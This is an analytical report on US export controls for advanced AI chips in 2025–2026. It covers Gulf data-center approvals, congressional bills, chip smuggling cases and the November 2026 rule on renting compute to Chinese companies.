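Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which could each block a Data Center VEU, have no formal role. The new rule sets no chip limits or data center security standard and doesn't require operators to report their rental customers. BIS's separate bans on dangerous end uses and users still apply, and any requirements agreed privately with G42 may remain in force.

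BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's investments in the United States, its improving export controls and its help in the war against Iran. It also said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati company. A former Commerce official said the new arrangement left no room for debate within the administration about licenses for companies like G42 (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Those licenses had been contentious partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Her charge about the administration's motives is hard to dismiss when so few officials make the decision and the security terms are not public.

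The war also showed that data centers can be attacked, a danger that licensing cannot address. Amazon reported in March 2026 that drones had hit two of its data centers in the UAE and that a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. American ownership did not protect the sites and may have made them more attractive targets. By November, businesses in the Gulf were worried about turmoil at Nvidia, which Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, described as a threat to the region's plans. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, thought that uncertainty about US policy might help Gulf technology companies.

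### American operators and local buyers

The best argument for selling through Microsoft is that the US government can punish it. Microsoft has its headquarters, most of its executives and a lot of government business in the United States. G42 has less to lose there, but it depends on future chip deliveries, and the 2027 deadline gives BIS a chance to use that dependence. An American operator also keeps its own customer records, which BIS can demand without going through a foreign government.

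The two routes overlap. Microsoft works with G42 to sell AI services to Emirati government bodies and businesses, and G42 is building Stargate UAE, the cluster meant to house many of the chips. An American company can own the processors and choose who rents them while a local company controls much of the site. The split of chips between American and Emirati companies is therefore a weaker guide to security than it seems. It would matter more who controls access to the building, who can log in as an administrator and who sees the customer list.

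The American companies had only a short head start. G42 was approved about two months after Microsoft, and by July 2026 both could import chips without a license. Outsiders can't compare how well they have complied because no inspection results have been published. The case for the US-run route in the UAE rests on American companies being easier to hold responsible, rather than on a record of fewer leaks.

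### Promoting exports and selling to China

The administration wanted to extend the Gulf approach to other countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered Commerce to create the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data center equipment, AI models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The government can then help with financing and diplomacy. The packages must still comply with export controls, so the program does not replace a license. The program favors sellers that can assemble a complete package, which hyperscalers can do more easily than companies that only make chips or rent them out.

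In March 2026 reporters learned of a draft rule that would have applied worldwide, including to close allies. As 3DTested described it, an order of up to 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a quick review. Larger projects would have needed permission before applying for a license, and their operators would have had to disclose their business activities and perhaps accept inspections. An operator that wanted 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would also have needed security assurances from its host government and a commitment to invest in American AI infrastructure.

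Measured by TPP, 200,000 GB300s equal about 760,000 H100s, so the heaviest conditions would have affected only a few projects. But the draft would have required a midsized French or Japanese cloud company to seek permission that it hadn't needed in practice since the Diffusion Rule's withdrawal. Commerce called the Biden rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and denied that it was bringing it back. It said it was discussing how to formalize its Middle East agreements. It later dropped the draft, so countries without a deal had to apply under the older rules.

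Sales to China, meanwhile, became easier. A January 2026 BIS rule allows case-by-case review of exports of H200-class chips, within limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. It may send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before the shipment leaves the country.

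The buyer must check its customers and prevent unauthorized remote use, and the application must list remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These conditions on customers are stricter than the published ones BIS set for G42 six months later. The difference makes sense if a Chinese buyer is riskier, but a Chinese company could also try to rent chips in Abu Dhabi. The rule also, oddly, gives a Chinese company a case-by-case review if it wants H200s for a data center in Shanghai, but a presumption of denial if it wants them in Germany.

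### Whether BIS had to tell Congress

The Diffusion Rule remained in the federal regulations throughout this period because BIS had announced its rescission but not completed it. In November 2025 Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required BIS to send it to Congress before it took effect, and Congress could then vote to strike it down.

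Commerce argued that it had only begun to rescind the rule and had told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, GAO agreed that a planned rescission was not yet a final decision that Congress could review. But it found that an order never to enforce the rule against anyone was final and changed companies' rights and obligations. GAO distinguished such an order from an agency's decision about which offenders to pursue first. Commerce had weakened its position by writing that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

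GAO cannot force BIS to enforce the caps, and Congress would need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, to strike down the non-enforcement policy. The decision mainly created a legal risk for exporters. Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transactions against the Diffusion Rule because it was still in effect and the government has five years to bring a case. A later administration might struggle to punish companies that had relied on the non-enforcement policy, but exporters could not rule it out.

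On May 31, BIS confirmed in guidance that its older controls still applied. Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* explains that these include the license requirement for Chinese companies' sites abroad, which the non-enforcement policy never covered.

### The bills in Congress

Some members of Congress wanted rules that the administration couldn't waive and tried to attach them to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act.

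The GAIN AI Act would have made chip sellers fill orders from American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern", according to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, written for a group that supported the act. The Senate included it in its defense bill in October 2025. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* listed Microsoft among the supporters and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among the opponents. Much of this is explained by their interests, since Microsoft buys enormous numbers of chips and would have moved ahead of Chinese customers in the queue, while Nvidia would have lost some freedom to choose its buyers. According to Lawfare, negotiators dropped the act from the final defense package after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. It has not become law. A month later BIS put a similar protection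 for American customers into the H200 rule, but an administration can change a regulation much more easily than a law.

The Chip Security Act would address diversion by requiring exported chips, within a year of the bill becoming law, to have a way to verify that nobody had moved them to a forbidden destination. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) accepted several methods, including on-site audits and signals that reveal a chip's location. It would also have accepted regular certifications from a company headquartered in the US that all its chips were accounted for, if Commerce was satisfied that the company kept secure control of them. A hyperscaler could therefore comply by certifying its own chips, while an operator without an American parent would need an audit or a technical check.

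The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill. Nvidia objected to "backdoors" and "kill switches" in its chips, but the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill's text rules out any requirement for a kill switch. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could build the safeguards (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which would let a smuggler prepare for inspections. That weakness matters less for location signals, which an operator can't easily arrange in advance.

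A third bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The version Representative Brian Mast introduced in the House in December 2025 would also have let "trusted" American companies send chips without a license to data centers they controlled in countries outside the restricted group. This exemption would have written the preference for American operators into law.

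The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act were close to passage in December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, had listed them for the Senate's defense bill, along with the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that spy allegations surrounding Nvidia's leadership had added to the pressure on Congress. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman and the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach three chip bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congressional leaders had yet to release the final text, so it was unclear whether the exemption for trusted companies had survived.

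The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to rented computing. Export law mainly covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and the bill would let BIS also control foreign users' access to chips over a network. BIS would decide which customers and services to restrict, so the cost to cloud companies would depend on its regulations. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it was not among the three bills listed for the defense package in July. BIS issued its own rule on remote access in November without waiting for the bill.

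## Smuggling, rented compute and the November 2026 rule

Before BIS issued its November rule, Chinese companies got restricted American chips by smuggling them into China, which was a crime, or by renting them in data centers elsewhere, which was mostly legal. Hyperscalers compare well with other chip owners on smuggling, but their record on renting is weaker.

### How many chips smugglers moved

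In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They had to infer these numbers from public evidence, such as press reports of individual deals.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months, citing sales contracts, company filings and people who knew of the deals. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would be 25,000 to 40,000 chips, or 100,000 to 160,000 a year at that rate. The calculation is crude because smuggled chips sell at a premium and the Financial Times and CNAS estimates cover different years, but it gives some support to the CNAS median. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen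 Huang, had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion.

### Who held the smuggled chips

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with using a sham real estate company in Tampa to buy Nvidia chips for China. According to the indictment, 400 A100s were exported before agents stopped later shipments.

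The buyers in both cases were small American companies. A sale inside the United States needs no export license, so the smugglers could get the chips without applying to BIS. A list of approved data centers abroad wouldn't have prevented these purchases. Distributors might have prevented them by asking why a real estate company wanted AI servers.

A vetting program would have had a better chance in a much larger case. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. The prosecutors alleged that after the real servers had left, the defendants set up thousands of dummies for auditors to find. If the allegation is true, an inspector could have visited, counted the machines and approved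 the site, though a chip that reported its location would have been harder to fake.

None of these cases involved chips from a hyperscaler's own data center. Microsoft or Amazon earns far more by renting out a chip for years than by selling it illegally. A smuggling conviction would also endanger the rest of either company's business, while a company recently set up to buy servers has much less to lose.

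Megaspeed is harder to classify. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes it as a Singapore-based data center business supplied by Nvidia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, which had split off from a Chinese video game company, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia replied that it had found no evidence of diversion.

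BIS would have examined Megaspeed's ownership history and customer list under the 2024 Data Center VEU. But that program covered only countries where advanced chips already required a license, which excluded Singapore and Malaysia, Southeast Asia's two main data center hubs. Operators there could buy chips without vetting, so they had no reason to apply.

### Renting instead of buying

Even if every Megaspeed chip had stayed where it belonged, Chinese customers could have used it over a network. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS reasoned similarly that letting a foreign customer remotely use a program on an American server was not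 an export, as long as the customer couldn't download the software or receive code, a license key or controlled technology.

This makes less sense for AI training, where a customer can rent a cluster for three months and leave with a finished model, than it did when export controls mostly covered objects and blueprints. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta that belonged to Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company. INF Tech would have needed a license to buy the same chips, even for a site in Indonesia.

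American cloud companies had Chinese customers too. In August 2024 Reuters found at least 11 organizations in Chinese procurement documents that had sought restricted American technology through the cloud. Four named Amazon Web Services as the provider, though they reached it through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon account to use Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The Information reported the same year that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States.

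The university's purchase and ByteDance's arrangement suggest that American ownership alone does not keep restricted users away. Neither shows a hyperscaler breaking the rules, because the purchase was tiny and the arrangement was legal. A hyperscaler has a strong reason to stop its chips from going missing, but a Chinese tenant is a paying customer whom it will turn away only if the law requires it. The Amazon case also shows that a cloud company may know which reseller pays the bill but not who uses the machines.

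### The guidance of May 31, 2026

BIS first dealt with Chinese companies that bought chips abroad. Its May 31 guidance confirmed that their subsidiaries outside China still needed a license for advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) gave Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350x as examples of such chips, and reported that Trump officials disagreed over whether a loophole had existed.

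BIS had imposed this requirement in 2023, but the Diffusion Rule later created doubt about whether it still applied. That rule restated or reinforced some older policies. When BIS stopped enforcing it, companies couldn't be sure which of those policies were still in force, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur might have argued that it could buy Blackwell chips freely. After May 31 it could no longer argue this, but it could still rent the chips from another company nearby.

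### The license for renting to Chinese companies

BIS released its rule on rented compute in mid-November, days after Huang resigned from Nvidia, as Combs (2026) noted in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*. Work on the rule probably began before he resigned, since officials are unlikely to have written thirty pages of regulation in a few days, and Wiley Rein described the rule as long-awaited. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, nevertheless called it the first policy response to the events around Huang. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

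BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which uses "SI" (super intelligence) instead of "AI", took effect on November 19. It restricts shipments of chips based on who will use them, rather than declaring that renting is an export. A seller now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by declining to ask.

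Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP. At about 15,800 TPP per H100, that is roughly 760 H100s, or 200 of the newer GB300s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would total about three times the threshold even if each were no faster than an H100.

How strict this is depends on what the tenant wants to do. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights. A much smaller project would be feasible. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the full training of its V3 model in 2024, on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That would take about five months on 760 H100s.

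A tenant might try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places. BIS anticipated this by adding up the computing power of "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance work as a single system. Unlinked sites would apparently not count together, and a company could use them to run models for customers or conduct many small experiments. Using them for one large training run would be harder, because it needs fast connections.

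The control also covers chips already abroad. If a data center in Jakarta buys chips for Indonesian banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, the owner or operator needs a license for the change. Data centers that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements can be contested. That is understandable, since BIS had told companies for years that renting was outside its rules.

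BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, so ByteDance could keep renting chips to pick videos for TikTok users' feeds. The operator has to find out whether a customer is using the chips for recommendations or to train a language model, which can be difficult because cloud companies usually promise not to look at their customers' work.

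The rule leaves out data centers in the United States. The license applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't cover a server shipped from California to Virginia. A Chinese company therefore seems to be outside the new control if it rents chips from Oracle in Virginia, but it is covered if it rents the same chips from Oracle in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS broader power over rentals.

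### Five countries and the American exemption

BIS also began requiring a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

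The five-country requirement doesn't apply to chips for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips reports the shipments. Reports are monthly, and the first were due on December 1, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter.

In its summary of the rule, BIS lists no security conditions for the exemption, such as FedRAMP High or inspections, and no limit on the number of chips. American companies remain subject to the control on renting out compute. For example, Microsoft can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license unless it knows the site will supply more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese AI company.

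The exemption doesn't cover the Gulf. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule restored the earlier license requirements for the country groups that include Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. So American companies still need a license for Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Under the July 2026 rule, eight of them don't need one for the UAE.

| Who will receive the chips | In Malaysia | In Saudi Arabia | In Poland |
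|---|---|---|---|
| US company | No license, if the shipment is reported | License | No license |
| Malaysian or French company | License | License | No license |
| Chinese company | License | License | License |
| Any company renting over 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, except for recommender systems | License | License | License |

Microsoft needs permission to send chips to Riyadh but not to Kuala Lumpur, even though BIS has just singled out Malaysia for its diversion risk. This is odd, but it makes more sense if BIS thinks the danger comes from local buyers. The evidence on smuggling partly supports that view, since the buyer in the Super Micro case was a little-known company in the region, not an American cloud provider.

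But Hao Global was American too. A Texas headquarters is weak evidence that a company is honest, and a smuggler can register a business there more easily than in most countries. Under the exemption, a company like Hao Global might order chips for a supposed data center in Malaysia without a license. The seller's report would give BIS a name and a destination to check, which would be a risk for the smuggler, but BIS might not see it until the chips had been moved elsewhere. An exemption limited to companies that already run large data centers would have avoided most of this danger.

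### Headquarters and vetting

When BIS created the Data Center VEU in 2024, its head, Alan Estevez, promised to "rigorously vet applicants" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS's guidelines for the program, which were still in the regulations in August 2026, covered applicants' respect for human rights as well as the security standards. A foreign company could in principle meet such guidelines by spending money and changing how it worked, but it can meet a requirement to be headquartered in the US only by moving there or finding an American parent company.

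BIS can apply the headquarters test in minutes, while a full review would take its small staff months. But the test puts Microsoft and a six-month-old start-up in the same category. The reports also come from whoever ships the chips, so BIS can learn from them where a processor went but not necessarily who is using it.

The November rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the Data Center VEU, but BIS's summary doesn't mention the program, and it is unclear whether the program still exists. Gayed writes that BIS removed it. Because BIS had created the program in a separate rule in 2024, the repeal of the Diffusion Rule may have abolished only the universal and national versions that the Diffusion Rule added, rather than the whole program. Morrison Foerster describes the repeal as covering most, but not all, of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

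The answer matters most to local cloud companies in the five countries. They had no use for VEU status while they could import chips freely. Now that they need licenses, a Malaysian operator willing to open its records and facilities to inspection would benefit from VEU status. If the program is gone, that operator must apply for a license for each sale, while an American competitor in Malaysia only has its shipments reported.

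### Reactions

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule for "closing dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) emphasized the extra scrutiny for sales to data centers run by third parties.

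Gayed saw the same rule as deregulation. He welcomed the end of the Diffusion Rule's country caps and thought the exemption would favor American companies over foreign competitors in five fast-growing cloud markets. He was also recommending Nvidia's shares to his readers. His account is more convincing on the hyperscalers than on Nvidia. The exemption makes it easier for Nvidia to sell to Microsoft in Singapore, but Nvidia's other customers there now need licenses, and some of them bought chips to rent to Chinese companies.

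Morrison Foerster focused more on compliance. It advised operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count those sites as one, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also identified the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for public comment. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, when data centers with large Chinese tenants will have less than a month left to obtain a license.
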